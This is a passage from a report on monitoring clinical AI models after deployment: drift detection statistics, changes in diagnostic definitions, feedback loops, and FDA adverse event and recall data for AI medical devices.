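A model can also fail because its data don't reach it. The Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, runs 17 imaging algorithms that its own staff developed. The clinic team's paper, *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026), describes how two of them stopped running. Staff had changed the name of a type of MRI scan, so the hospital's software no longer sent those scans to an algorithm that maps nerve pathways in the brain. A change in technical architecture stopped data from reaching the other, which outlines the prostate for radiotherapy.

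The team noticed the problem because a weekly email listed how often each algorithm had run, and the counts for two of them had dropped to zero. Together the two normally ran about 60 times a week, out of more than 10,000 runs across all the algorithms, so a single total would have hidden the drop. Technicians ran the first algorithm on request until the team updated the routing rules. The team retired the second because the hospital already had an alternative.

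Neither algorithm had become less accurate, so an accuracy test would not have detected the problem. The harm from such a failure is delay. When another Mayo algorithm, which outlines arteries in the head and neck, failed to produce a result, specialists had to outline them from scratch, and the median time rose from 19 to 44 minutes.

A model is more dangerous when it keeps running on old data. At the intensive care unit in Bern whose alarm logs Noori and colleagues studied, a system estimates the risk that a patient's circulation will fail. One input is lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. The researchers looked at 72 patients whose circulation did fail within the next eight hours. The average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last lactate result was less than two hours old, but 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old.

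The model had apparently learned to give patients a lower risk score when they had no recent test, because doctors order tests when they are worried. A doctor could easily mistake the falling score for an improvement in the patient. The developers had foreseen this risk and tested for it before release. They found only a minor effect, but their test left out the times when lactate or blood pressure readings were missing, which is when the problem is worst.

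A re-run cannot capture any effect that a model's alarms have on the data it later receives. In the Bern logs, doctors ordered a lactate test 74% of the time in the four hours after an alarm, compared with 60% at other times. If the alarms prompted some of those tests, the model was changing its own future inputs. But the doctors may instead have seen for themselves that the patient was getting worse, and the logs are not enough to separate the two explanations.

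### Changes in what patients do

A model can also become less accurate when patients' behaviour changes. The Mount Sinai hospitals in New York use a model from Epic to predict who will miss an appointment. Over eight months in 2025 it made 2.9 million predictions for 791,319 patients, with an AUC of 0.646. Noori and colleagues matched the model's logs to national weather records and found that during heat waves, floods, storms and other severe weather, the share of missed appointments rose by an average of 5.5 percentage points and the AUC fell by up to 0.084.

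The model also performed poorly on evening appointments, predicting that patients would miss 32% of them when they missed 59%. Evening clinics were different from those at other times, with women's health making up 42% of visits rather than 6%. Evening appointments accounted for only 0.07% of predictions, so the error had almost no effect on the overall results.

The stakes are lower here than in intensive care, and US law would probably treat the tool as administrative software, not a medical device. But a single average can also hide a serious error in a small group of patients when the model is clinical.

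### How good is the evidence that models stay stable?

Older studies support the view that models' ability to rank patients by risk lasts longer than other aspects of their performance. Guan and colleagues describe one that followed four models for predicting deaths in Maryland hospitals, using 1.83 million discharge records from 2016 to 2018. The models remained effective for more than a year after training and then gradually declined. In another study, seven models for acute kidney injury continued to rank patients about equally well over nine years, but their calibration worsened. Models of heart surgery risk in the UK, tested on data from 2012 to 2019, performed worse over time.

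Over longer periods, some decline seems common. *Emerging algorithmic bias* followed models that predict death, readmission and pneumonia after surgery from 2014 to 2023, and accuracy and calibration worsened in all three. The researchers updated a model whenever its calibration slipped, twice for mortality, four times for pneumonia and six times for readmission. The updates kept calibration steady in the mortality and pneumonia models but did not restore their accuracy. Only the readmission model recovered both accuracy and calibration. A manufacturer that corrects a model's calibration therefore can't assume it has fixed the model's other faults.

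Recent evidence from live use covers much shorter periods. At a hospital in San Diego, researchers monitored a language model that extracts information for reports on sepsis care. They saw no sign of data shift over three months, and repeated runs for the same patient and question agreed 95.4% of the time. But the study covered only 60 patients and three months, and a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Short periods can also exaggerate a problem. In Bern, the gap in AUC between men and women briefly reached 0.31 in early 2026 and then shrank, probably because each 18-day window included so few patients.

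*Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* notes that most research on drift uses registries or research datasets. In live use, data may arrive later or reach the model in a different form. Researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee avoided this problem by checking, month by month, the predictions that two models had made in live use. This is closer to what patients experience, but Vanderbilt's records might not show, for example, that a patient was readmitted to another hospital. Dedalus also found that its models' average AUC was almost the same in live use (0.942) as on old records (0.948).

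Companies often have the best access to data on their own products, but they choose what to measure. In *Model Drift Analysis in Real-World Use of an AI Breast Cancer Screening*, Onieva, Louis and colleagues (2022) examined whether a commercial mammography tool's outputs stayed stable over a year of clinical use. Such a check could reveal a jump like Mia's, but stable outputs would not prove that the tool was still accurate, because measuring accuracy requires knowing which women had cancer.

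### Which changes could a test before release have foreseen?

Most of these cases match one of the four causes of decline that the FDA lists in its 2025 draft guidance.

| Case | Closest cause in the FDA's list | What a test before release could have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Mammography update | Shift in input data | That recall depends on the machine's software, if the test covered several versions |
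| New LDH kit | Shift in input data | How far the scores would move if LDH values changed |
| Rising alerts at hospital M | Shift in input data, if fuller records were the cause | Whether the model flags more patients when their records are longer |
| Fewer events among veterans | Change in prevalence | How far PPV would fall at a lower event rate |
| Renamed scans at Mayo | Shift in input data, loosely | That a change of name stops the algorithm, if the test covered the hospital's routing software |
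| Old lactate results in Bern | Corrupted data, which includes missing values | That risk scores fall as results age, if the test included incomplete records |
| Severe weather in New York | None | That predictions are worse on days with severe weather |

The weather case doesn't fit the FDA's list well because the list covers the behaviour of people who use the device, not of patients. It doesn't fit Rotalinti and colleagues' list well either, because the causes they give for concept drift all concern labels, codes or the model's cut-off. The nearest match is "hidden variables", which they place under input drift, but a storm can make the same patient, with the same appointment, more likely to stay at home. A manufacturer that used their list to look for concept drift would check guidelines and codes, and could overlook a change in how people behave.

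In most of these cases a manufacturer could have estimated the effect of a change without knowing when it would happen. Kheiron could not have tested Mia on version 1.8 before that version existed, and Clalit's developers could not have known in 2020 which LDH kit its laboratories would buy in 2023. But by altering the LDH values in their test data before release, Clalit's developers could have learned that LDH had little influence on the scores. Doing the same for other inputs would have shown where a new kit would affect the scores most.

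Image models are harder to test this way because a software update can alter the whole image at once. Cai, Golatta and colleagues (2025) note in *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning* that imaging software changes frequently and that the effect on AI models is unclear. A manufacturer can reduce the uncertainty by testing on as many machines and software versions as possible, but it will still need to test again when a new version comes out.

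Hospital staff knew the dates of several of these changes in advance. Engineers scheduled the mammography upgrades, and Clalit planned the switch to a new kit. A laboratory can run the old and new kits on the same blood samples before it switches, and a screening service can upgrade one machine first and watch its recall rate for a few weeks. Either check would cost little, but the people planning the change would have to know that a model depends on their equipment.

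## Can monitoring detect a change of definition?

Monitoring can detect a change of definition only if it compares the model's outputs with diagnoses made under the new criteria. Checking inputs or outputs alone takes less work, because nobody has to establish what was wrong with each patient, but a new definition can leave both unchanged.

### Comparing inputs

Guan and colleagues describe input monitoring as a comparison between a reference period, such as the months before release, and a recent one. Software calculates a measure of difference, δ, between the two sets of patients and raises an alarm if it exceeds a chosen limit, ε:

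δ(P_ref, P_cur) > ε

A common choice for δ is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which covers one input at a time. Take creatinine. For any value x, F₀(x) is the share of reference patients at or below x, and F₁(x) is the share of recent patients. The statistic is the largest gap between the two shares:

D = maxₓ |F₀(x) − F₁(x)|

With n₀ and n₁ patients in the two periods, a gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.36 × √((n₀ + n₁) / (n₀ × n₁)). For 1,000 patients in each period the limit is about 0.06, so an alarm would go off if the share of patients below some creatinine value rose from 50% to 57%. For 100,000 patients in each period the limit is about 0.006, so a clinically unimportant difference can set off the alarm.

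Kullback-Leibler divergence compares how common each value was with how common it is now:

D_KL(P₀‖P₁) = Σₓ P₀(x) × log(P₀(x) / P₁(x))

For a continuous measurement, an integral replaces the sum. If half of a hospital's patients used to arrive through the emergency department and 60% do now, the divergence is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.4), or about 0.02. Identical distributions give zero. If a value that occurred in the reference period no longer occurs, the formula requires dividing by zero.

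A divergence of 0.02 might be due to chance. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains how to test for this. The analyst pools the patients from both periods, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recalculates the divergence, repeating the split perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits differ at least as much as the real periods did, chance is an unlikely explanation.

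In the invented example of 10,000 patients, an expert body widened the definition of a disease and the records stayed the same. F₀ and F₁ are therefore identical for every input. Both measures are zero, so lowering the alarm limit would not help. Even if new test orders set off an alarm, it would look like one caused by a new laboratory analyser.

### Comparing outputs

Output monitors apply the same kind of comparison to the model's scores, its confidence or the share of patients it flags. A locked model gives the same outputs for the same inputs, so the model in the example flags 10% of patients before and after the revision.

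A policy brief from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, describes a more elaborate monitor for software that detects bleeding in the brain. It compares the software's output with that of five independent models and treats disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. This can warn a radiologist about an unusual scan. But if all six models were trained on the old criteria, they may well agree on an answer that is wrong under the new ones.

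Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, tested this blind spot on 1.37 million loans, whose outcomes also take months to appear. Four monitors tracked the borrowers' features and the distribution, uncertainty and confidence of the model's scores. When the experiment changed only the relation between features and outcomes, none of the four readings changed in any period. This result was largely to be expected because the monitors did not use outcomes, and the same reasoning applies to monitors of medical models that don't use patient outcomes.

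*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that collecting more unlabelled data gives a more precise picture of the inputs but does not reveal which labelling rule goes with them. Some methods estimate accuracy without new labels, but only by assuming something about how the old and new data are related. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), they commonly assume that P(y|X) has stayed the same, but a new definition changes P(y|X).

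One such method, importance weighting, gives more weight to previously labelled patients of the kinds that have become more common. In the 10,000-patient example no kind of patient has become more common, so every weight is 1 and the estimated sensitivity is still the old 80%, although the true figure is 63%.

Black box shift estimation, which Dolin and colleagues suggest for estimating a change in prevalence, fails in a similar way. It uses the share of patients flagged and the model's old error rates. The model used to flag 80% of cases and 3.9% of everyone else, and it now flags 10% of all patients. If π is the prevalence:

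0.10 = 0.80 × π + 0.039 × (1 − π)

The solution is π = 8%, the old prevalence, although 12% of patients now have the disease. A manager would be worse off with these two estimates than with none, because both look like evidence that nothing has changed.

### What label-free monitors found in chest X-rays

Label-free monitoring is still useful for other kinds of drift. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 239,235 chest X-rays from 78,542 adults. The images came from a hospital group in Mississauga, Ontario, between 2016 and 2020, a period that included the arrival of COVID-19. The model was designed to detect 14 findings, such as pneumonia.

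The researchers compared three monitors with the usual practice of tracking the model's accuracy. The first compressed each image into 512 numbers and compared those between periods. The second compared the model's 14 outputs. The third combined the two. All three used maximum mean discrepancy, a test that compares many variables at once.

The combined monitor detected both the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, though with a delay. The model's average AUC hardly changed. Kore and colleagues reasonably conclude that accuracy is a poor guide to whether the data have drifted. The AUC also measured only how well the model identified the 14 original findings, which did not include COVID-19, so it could not show that doctors now had a new disease to look for.

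In a second set of experiments, the researchers compared 4,000 reference images with 4,000 others, drawing between 5% and 50% of the others from a single group of patients. The combined monitor detected a change after a 5% addition of patients aged 18 to 35, but only after a 30% addition of patients over 65. The researchers could not explain the difference and worry, reasonably, that such a monitor would protect some groups of patients better than others.

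Detection depended heavily on sample size. With 4,000 images in each set, the monitor detected an addition of men once it reached 40%, but with 500 it was far from detecting one even at 50%. A large radiology department might take 4,000 chest X-rays in days, while a small one might need months.

The study did not test a change in labelling rules, because the researchers used the CheXpert labeller throughout. They warn that drift can affect automatic labels too, so a steady accuracy figure may mean only that the labels have changed along with the data. Vallijah Subasri, who co-wrote the study, also led a study of label-free detection that *JAMA Network Open* published in 2025. Any label-free method would also miss a change of definition that left inputs and outputs the same.

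Label-free monitors can also raise an alarm over changes that affect no patient's result. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful* tested two chest X-ray models on 30 kinds of altered image, such as blurred or darkened ones. A monitor of the models' internal representation of the images raised an alarm in 97% of tests, and a monitor of their outputs did so in 52%. The researchers then made six changes to the internal representation that left every output the same to many decimal places, and the internal monitor raised an alarm for all six. A hospital that relied on this monitor could spend its time investigating harmless changes while missing a change of definition.

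### Comparing predictions with outcomes

The third kind of monitor compares the model's answers with what doctors later found. In Guan and colleagues' notation, there is an alarm when a performance measure m for the model f falls more than a set margin, δₘ, below its value in the original validation data:

m(f; D_t) < m(f; D_val) − δₘ

D_t is a set of recent patients with labels, and measured sensitivity depends on where those labels come from. If the hospital's reporting software still applies the old criteria, measured sensitivity in the example stays at 80%. If doctors are adopting the new definition gradually and half of the patients have been labelled under each, measured sensitivity is 70%. That figure is not the model's sensitivity under either definition, and it will keep falling as more doctors switch, so the monitoring team may think the model is gradually getting worse.

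Even with new labels, whether monitoring detects the change depends on the measure used. In the example, sensitivity falls and PPV rises. Negative predictive value (NPV), the share of unflagged patients who don't have the disease, falls only from 98.2% to 95.1%, even though missed cases rise from 160 to 440. A rule that NPV must stay above 95% would still be met.

Calibration gives a clearer signal. Risk scores that were accurate before the revision add up to 800 expected cases, but doctors now count 1,200. Chakraborty (2026) argues in *Beyond P-Values* for monitoring calibration error continuously. In a simulation where the disease's prevalence gradually changed, calibration error rose from 0.02 to 0.12 while AUC stayed around 0.83. Calibration error would also show a change of definition, again provided that the observed rate comes from new labels.

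Hospitals are starting to produce those labels with language models. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a system that extracts diagnoses from radiology reports and compares them with an imaging model's predictions. Local staff inspect the disagreements. Like the American College of Radiology's registry, the system could reveal a definition shift that nobody had announced. But the labelling model's instructions contain a definition of their own.

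*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) is about "AI judges", models that grade text written by other models. It cites an audit of three commercial note-taking systems in which researchers changed only the judge's instructions, and the share of suspected errors that the judge confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. A hospital that edits its labelling model's prompt can therefore change a definition as thoroughly as a committee can.

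Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend rescoring a fixed set of clinician-labelled cases to see whether the judge has changed. They also recommend that clinicians review new cases, because the fixed set does not show how the judge performs on current patients. Both checks would suit a labelling model, as long as somebody updates the fixed labels when the criteria change.

They mainly warn against using a judge's scores to choose or train the model being judged, because this favours errors the judge misses. For example, if the judge were a labelling model that still applied the 1991 sepsis criteria, and a manufacturer kept whichever update scored best against its labels, each update could move the product further from current practice while its score improved.

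### How many patients does it take?

A hospital that suspects a change of definition does not need an enormous study. Suppose it wants to tell the new sensitivity, p₁, from the expected 80%, p₀. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm in either direction and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall. The usual normal approximation for the number of cases is:

n = [1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

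With p₁ at 63.3%, the unrounded figure from the example, n is about 51. All 51 patients must be confirmed cases under the new definition. At a prevalence of 12%, the hospital would have to check about 425 randomly chosen patients to find that many.

The number of patients needed rises quickly for smaller changes and rarer diseases. Detecting a fall from 80% to 77% takes about 1,440 cases, or 12,000 patients. If only 2.9% of patients have the disease, roughly the rate of Sepsis-3 sepsis that Dutta and colleagues found, detecting even the large fall to 63% takes about 1,760 patients.

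A hospital that checks only the patients whom the model flagged can calculate the PPV but not the sensitivity. This saves work, since doctors examine many of those patients anyway, but the 440 missed cases are among the 9,000 unflagged patients, whom the hospital has not checked. Statisticians call this problem verification bias, which occurs when the test result determines who gets a definitive diagnosis.

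Checking only *unflagged* patients is a better way to reduce the number of patients to check. Under the old definition 1.8% of unflagged patients had the disease, and under the new one 4.9% do. The formula above gives about 200 patients to tell these rates apart. That approximation is rough with so few expected cases, and an exact calculation gives nearer 250, still well below 425. To work out the sensitivity, the hospital would then combine this result with the PPV from the flagged patients.

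### The case for formal tests

Dolin and colleagues argue that hospitals check their models too casually, with occasional manual reviews of average performance. They want monitoring to consist of statistical tests with known error rates, so that everyone can agree beforehand what will count as evidence of a problem. For performance, M₀ is the original value of the chosen measure, M₁ the current one and τ the largest fall that is clinically acceptable:

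H₀: M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ  against  H₁: M₀ − M₁ > τ

Setting τ before seeing the data prevents a manufacturer from deciding afterwards that a fall was tolerable. But if τ is five percentage points, the hospital in the example must show that sensitivity is below 75%, not just below 80%, and a one-sided test of that needs about 92 cases instead of 51.

Dolin and colleagues' scheme has two stages. The monitoring team first tests whether the data have shifted and, if so, tests whether performance has suffered. The first stage includes a test for concept drift, which needs labels. A hospital that left out this test to save money, and tested only the inputs, would never reach the second stage when the definition changed but the inputs did not.

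Even the full version could misclassify a widened definition as label shift, a change in how common the outcome is. Dolin and colleagues advise testing for label shift first, and for concept drift only if there is none. In the example, prevalence rises from 8% to 12%, so the first test would detect label shift. One remedy they give for label shift is to adjust the model's probabilities to the new rate. Like reweighting, this is the wrong correction when the new cases have milder disease.

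The paper acknowledges that both shifts can occur together. To detect this, it suggests also checking whether the typical case still looks the same. Here it does not, so the check could reveal the problem if the team had enough labelled cases. The paper leaves the changing meaning of labels to future work, so a hospital can follow the scheme carefully and still have no procedure for noticing that its labels are out of date.

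### Repeated tests and late labels

A test's 5% false alarm rate applies to a single run. If a hospital runs the test every month on new patients and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. If it monitors 20 unrelated inputs separately, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% each month. Staff who have to investigate that many false alarms will probably stop paying attention to them.

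The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart is an old solution from factory quality control. It adds up small departures from the expected result and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. In the example, each missed case could add 0.72 to the total and each detected case could subtract 0.28. The total never falls below zero. When the model misses 20% of cases, as expected, the total drifts down by 0.08 per case on average. When it misses 37%, the total rises by about 0.09 per case. The hospital chooses the limit so that false alarms are rare over the whole monitoring period, however often someone looks at the chart.

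A monitoring chart has to wait for labels. If clinicians at the hospital can review 50 randomly chosen records a month, they will need eight and a half months to reach 425. Other labels are delayed because the outcome itself takes time. A model that predicts readmission within 30 days can't have complete results for this month's patients until next month. In the meantime, doctors continue to act on predictions based on the old definition.

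### When the model changes the outcome

Treatment can make a model look less accurate than it is. Suppose a model flags 100 patients as likely to return to hospital, and 60 of them would do so without extra care. If doctors arrange early follow-up appointments that prevent 20 of those readmissions, the measured positive predictive value (PPV) is 40% instead of 60%.

Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), several of whom work at the FDA, show in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* that if clinicians tend to treat high-risk patients, the measured PPV will be too low and the measured NPV too high. Widening the definition raises PPV, so it could cancel out the effect of treatment and leave the measured PPV looking steady.

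The model did not alter outcomes for patients who received standard care, so monitoring could be limited to them. However, most of those patients had low scores, so they are not a fair sample, as Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) explain in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*. They suggest comparing patients with similar scores, for example by checking whether about 30% of untreated patients with a predicted risk of 30% go on to have the outcome. This works if the recorded data explain why some patients received treatment and others did not, or if any hidden selection stays constant over time.

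They combined this idea with a CUSUM chart and applied it to a calculator that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. The chart raised an alarm for a locked version during the COVID-19 pandemic, while a continually retrained version stayed well calibrated. The method becomes slow if doctors trust a model enough to treat nearly everyone with a high score, because few untreated patients remain to learn from. A new definition may also break the assumption of constant selection. For example, doctors who adopt new sepsis criteria are likely to change whom they treat at the same time.

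Withholding the model's advice from a random group of patients would give a cleaner comparison, but *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* notes that ethical, regulatory and clinical concerns can rule this out. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes a test for whether a model's predictions affect the outcomes, and suggests repeating it because the result can change. A hospital could use the test to decide whether it needs the more complicated methods.

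Feedback can also make a model look better than it is. The 2023 paper lists "circular definitions" as a possible bias and gives the example of emergency patients whom a hospital readmits partly because the model gave them a high score. Sepsis-3 labels can have the same problem because they depend partly on doctors' orders for antibiotics and cultures. If an alert prompts a doctor to order these for a patient whose organs are failing for some other reason, the patient may then meet the Sepsis-3 criteria, and the alert would be counted as correct.

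### Three remedies

Three remedies deal with the definition directly. They work best together, since each supplies something that the others lack.

| Remedy | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Watch for revised guidelines and code sets | Can give warning before doctors switch | Shows neither the effect on the model nor unannounced changes |
| Relabel stored cases | Measures the effect without waiting for new patients | Needs the measurements that the new criteria use |
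| Score current patients under both definitions | Separates a new definition from other drift | Doubles the labelling work |

A manufacturer or hospital can watch for revised definitions without statistics. It lists the diagnostic criteria, scoring systems and code sets behind each model's labels, and one named person regularly checks whether any of them has changed. That person could have learned of SOFA-2 on the day it was published, before any patient was labelled with it. This check should come before those in the MHRA expert group's sequence.

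Once a revision is known, the team can relabel stored records to see how much it matters. The 51 cases, or 425 patients, can come from an existing test set, so there may be no wait. If the records date from before the model's release, its advice cannot have affected the outcomes. If the published criteria only widen the definition, every old case remains a case, and the team needs to re-examine only the patients who were previously negative. But stored records represent the patients of a few years ago.

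Parallel scoring fills that gap. For some months after the switch, the hospital labels each patient in a random sample twice, once under each definition. If sensitivity is still 80% on the old labels but 63% on the new ones, the definition accounts for the difference, because the patients and the model's answers are the same in both calculations. If sensitivity has fallen to 63% on the old labels as well, the hospital should look for another cause, such as new equipment or missing data. The old labels also let the hospital continue its performance record while it builds a new one.

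The amount of extra work depends on the criteria. A computer can calculate both SOFA and SOFA-2 from the same measurements in moments. Where the label depends on clinical judgement, a doctor has to apply criteria that colleagues have abandoned, and may find it hard to keep the old and new definitions separate. Having different doctors apply each definition would avoid this, but some of the difference in the results would then come from differences in the doctors' judgement.

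Unannounced changes are the hardest to detect. Early sampling fell gradually at the Boston hospital that Yang and colleagues studied, and neither a list of guidelines nor a computer applying two versions of the criteria would have revealed it. To detect such changes, a hospital could ask outside clinicians to diagnose a small random sample of its patients each year, using the written criteria and without seeing the existing labels. If their diagnoses increasingly differ from the hospital's, its working definition has probably changed.

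## How much monitoring and reporting is done in practice?

Public records show very little monitoring or reporting. The FDA has no adverse event reports for about 95% of the AI devices that researchers have checked, and manufacturers have recalled about 5%. Companies do not have to publish their own monitoring, so these figures measure only how often problems reached the FDA. Problems may have occurred much more often.

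### Adverse event reports

The FDA keeps reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions in a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report certain events, and health professionals can report others. Reports about standalone software used to be rare. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* found 215 for standalone software product types among the 5.1 million reports from 2015 to 2019.

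Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined 823 AI devices cleared from 2010 to 2023 and found 943 reports. Three kinds of product account for almost three-quarters of the reports.

| Product | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| bioMérieux system that identifies microbes | 319 | 34% |
| Dario blood glucose monitor and app | 275 | 29% |
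| HeartFlow heart analysis | 101 | 11% |
| 17 other product types | 248 | 26% |

Babic and colleagues also state that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, against about 85% for devices without AI. The reports are heavily concentrated, but the paper's own count by product type does not support a figure as high as 98%. The four largest types have 776 reports, or 82%, and it takes twelve types to pass 98%.

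Most of the microbe reports describe a misidentified organism. Many of the errors seem to come from gaps in the system's library of known profiles, so of all the reports in the database, these come closest to describing an outdated reference standard. Laboratories probably noticed the errors because they could identify the same organism by another method, whereas a doctor who gets a low sepsis score has no second test to check it against.

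The number of reports is a poor guide to danger, partly because MAUDE does not record how often people use each device. Many of the Dario reports describe mistakes by the user, such as using an expired test strip. In both reports classified as deaths, there was no evidence that the device was the cause. A remote heart monitoring platform has only two reports, but both describe it failing to send emergency alerts to the right people.

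The number of reports researchers find depends on how they match reports to devices. In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) matched them by authorisation number. Although they searched the database up to November 2024, they found 489 reports, about half as many as Babic and colleagues. These concerned 36 of 691 devices. Devices cleared since 2021 were less likely to have a report than older ones (2.0% against 7.1%), but they had also been on sale for less time.

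### Why drift does not fit the form

Manufacturers have to report a malfunction if a repeat of it would probably kill or seriously injure someone. Babic and colleagues explain why this rule works better for broken parts than for statistical models. Suppose a model gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy. The model may still be working correctly, since one in five such patients should be healthy. But if it gives 100 patients an 80% chance each and only 30 have the disease, something is wrong. This kind of fault is visible only across many patients, and the reporting form covers single cases.

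Doctors may not report a model that has merely stopped being useful, either. Babic and colleagues imagine a triage tool that emergency doctors find unhelpful and start to ignore. Nobody would trace any resulting harm to the software, so nobody files a report. A tool that applies an old definition of sepsis could fall out of use in the same way.

Even when someone reports a problem, the report often lacks the details needed to recognise a change of definition. The location of the event is blank or marked "no information" in all 943 reports, and the date is missing in 32%, compared with 22% for devices generally. If several hospitals adopted SOFA-2 and their doctors began to complain, an analyst could not use these fields to see that the complaints clustered at those hospitals after the switch.

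The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025), a reply to the FDA's request for comments on real-world performance, points out that the reporting tool has categories only for malfunctions, injuries and deaths. The association suggests adding variables for a model's stability and for differences between its training data and the patients it now serves. These would help with input drift, but to capture changes in clinical definition, the form would also need a field for the diagnostic criteria the reporter was using.

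Babic and colleagues go further and propose that manufacturers update the FDA every three months if they have significantly changed the training data or if the conditions of use have substantially changed. A hospital's switch to new criteria could reasonably count as a change in conditions, but the manufacturer could report only the switches it knew about.

### Recalls

A recall can be a correction, such as a software fix, or a withdrawal. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices authorised up to August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 (4.8%), a median of 458 days after authorisation. Half of the recalls came between about nine months and three years after authorisation.

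That timing suggests faults present at release more than it suggests slow drift or a new definition. Doctors used essentially the same adult definition of sepsis from 1991 to 2016, so a recall over an outdated definition could come decades after authorisation. But the median is biased towards early recalls, because follow-up ended in August 2024, before the newest devices had been on the market long enough to have late ones.

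Ren and colleagues coded every problem reported for a device, in MAUDE or in safety notices from 18 European countries, and compared the codes of recalled devices with those of the rest. Twelve recalled devices had a reported problem with use, 11 with software and 10 with output. The paper concludes that problems with use most often triggered recalls, but the data do not quite show that, because a reported problem need not be the reason for the recall. Manufacturers issue the European notices when they correct a device, so a notice and a recall may also be two records of the same event.

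None of the 20 problem categories in the analysis is for drift. If a model gave wrong answers because a definition had changed, a coder would probably file the problem under "output", with every other kind of wrong answer.

Lin and colleagues looked directly at the reasons for recall. Manufacturers had recalled 40 of the 691 devices 113 times, and one device accounted for 27 of those recalls. Software faults caused 85 of the recalls. Images came out flipped, scans brought up the wrong patient, and systems calculated doses incorrectly or failed to start. The paper does not mention drift or a superseded definition in any of its examples. The closest are a device that displayed the wrong default reference ranges and one whose low sensitivity delayed diagnosis. Either fault could have come from an outdated standard, but a programming error is at least as likely. The paper gives one example for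 each device, not a reason for every recall, so some of the other recalls could have involved drift or a superseded definition.

Recalls were rarer among devices with a reported clinical performance study. Manufacturers had recalled 13 of the 505 devices with a reported study (2.6%), 17 of the 218 without one (7.8%), and 13 of the 180 with no information on whether there was one (7.2%). After Ren and colleagues adjusted for other differences, missing information was associated with a hazard of recall 1.39 times as high, but the 95% credible interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no true difference. They report that *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) also found more recalls among devices without reported validation.

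Although a clinical study before release cannot test a definition that does not yet exist, it gives the manufacturer a set of patients with known diagnoses to relabel if the definition changes. Outsiders would find this relabelling hard to do from the published record. According to *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, which covers the same 903 devices, only four of the 13 recalled devices with a clinical study had any published details of the study's design.

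### What hospitals can learn from public summaries

To tell whether a model has got worse, a hospital needs to know how well the model originally performed and how the manufacturer decided who had the disease. The FDA's public summaries often leave out the original performance. Lin and colleagues read the summaries for all 691 devices.

| Information in the summary | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
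| Study design | 368 | 53% |
| Sample size | 323 | 47% |
| Sensitivity | 166 | 24% |
| Performance in subgroups, such as by age or sex | 60 | 9% |
| PPV | 43 | 6% |
| Demographic make-up of the study population | 31 | 4% |
| Patient outcomes | 3 | under 1% |

A missing sensitivity figure is not always a failing, because some of these devices are scanners or image-processing tools that do not diagnose anything. For a diagnostic model it is a serious failing, because a hospital that measured a sensitivity of 63% on its own patients would not know whether the model's performance had declined or had always been at that level.

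Reporting has improved on bias but worsened on safety. Manufacturers assessed bias between groups of patients for 19% of devices cleared since 2021, up from 2.5% before. Over the same period the share of summaries with results from a safety assessment fell from 37% to 13%.

Lin and colleagues' checklist covered study design, efficacy, data availability, safety and bias. It did not include the reference standard, so the audit cannot show how many summaries name one or which version of the criteria they used. Some summaries do give this information, including the one for the Sepsis ImmunoScore. That device came through the De Novo route, whereas 97% of those in the audit came through the 510(k) route. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* argues that comparing each device with an older one lets gaps in the evidence carry over from one device to the next.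 Reference standards could carry over in the same way, because a company that wants results comparable with an older device's has a reason to keep that device's definition.

Monitoring plans seem to be rare. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found a plan for surveillance after release for only 9% of AI tools registered with the FDA. A manufacturer may well have an unpublished plan, since its quality system has to cover feedback and complaints. For a hospital, though, an unpublished plan is little better than none, because the hospital cannot check it. The public summary of a PCCP is another place to look, but Eglovitch reported that few manufacturers have one.

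### What hospital staff notice

Staff can report an AI error only if they recognise it, which is hard when they learn the right answer later or only a colleague learns it. If a clinical definition has changed, they would also need to know which criteria the tool uses.

Having a clinician review each output does not solve this by itself. Marcus Schabacker, chief executive of the US patient-safety non-profit ECRI, gave the example of a doctor who glances at an X-ray that AI software has already interpreted (Health Data Management, *ECRI says it will work with the FDA*, 2026). The hospital can record that the review took place, but the record does not show how often reviewers catch serious errors. Schabacker wants hospitals to decide what the reviewer must check and to audit whether the check works. He also wants them to decide, before they introduce a tool, who has the authority to intervene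 when it fails. If a sepsis committee adopts new criteria, somebody has to be able to suspend the old model's alerts that day, and a ward nurse probably does not have that authority.

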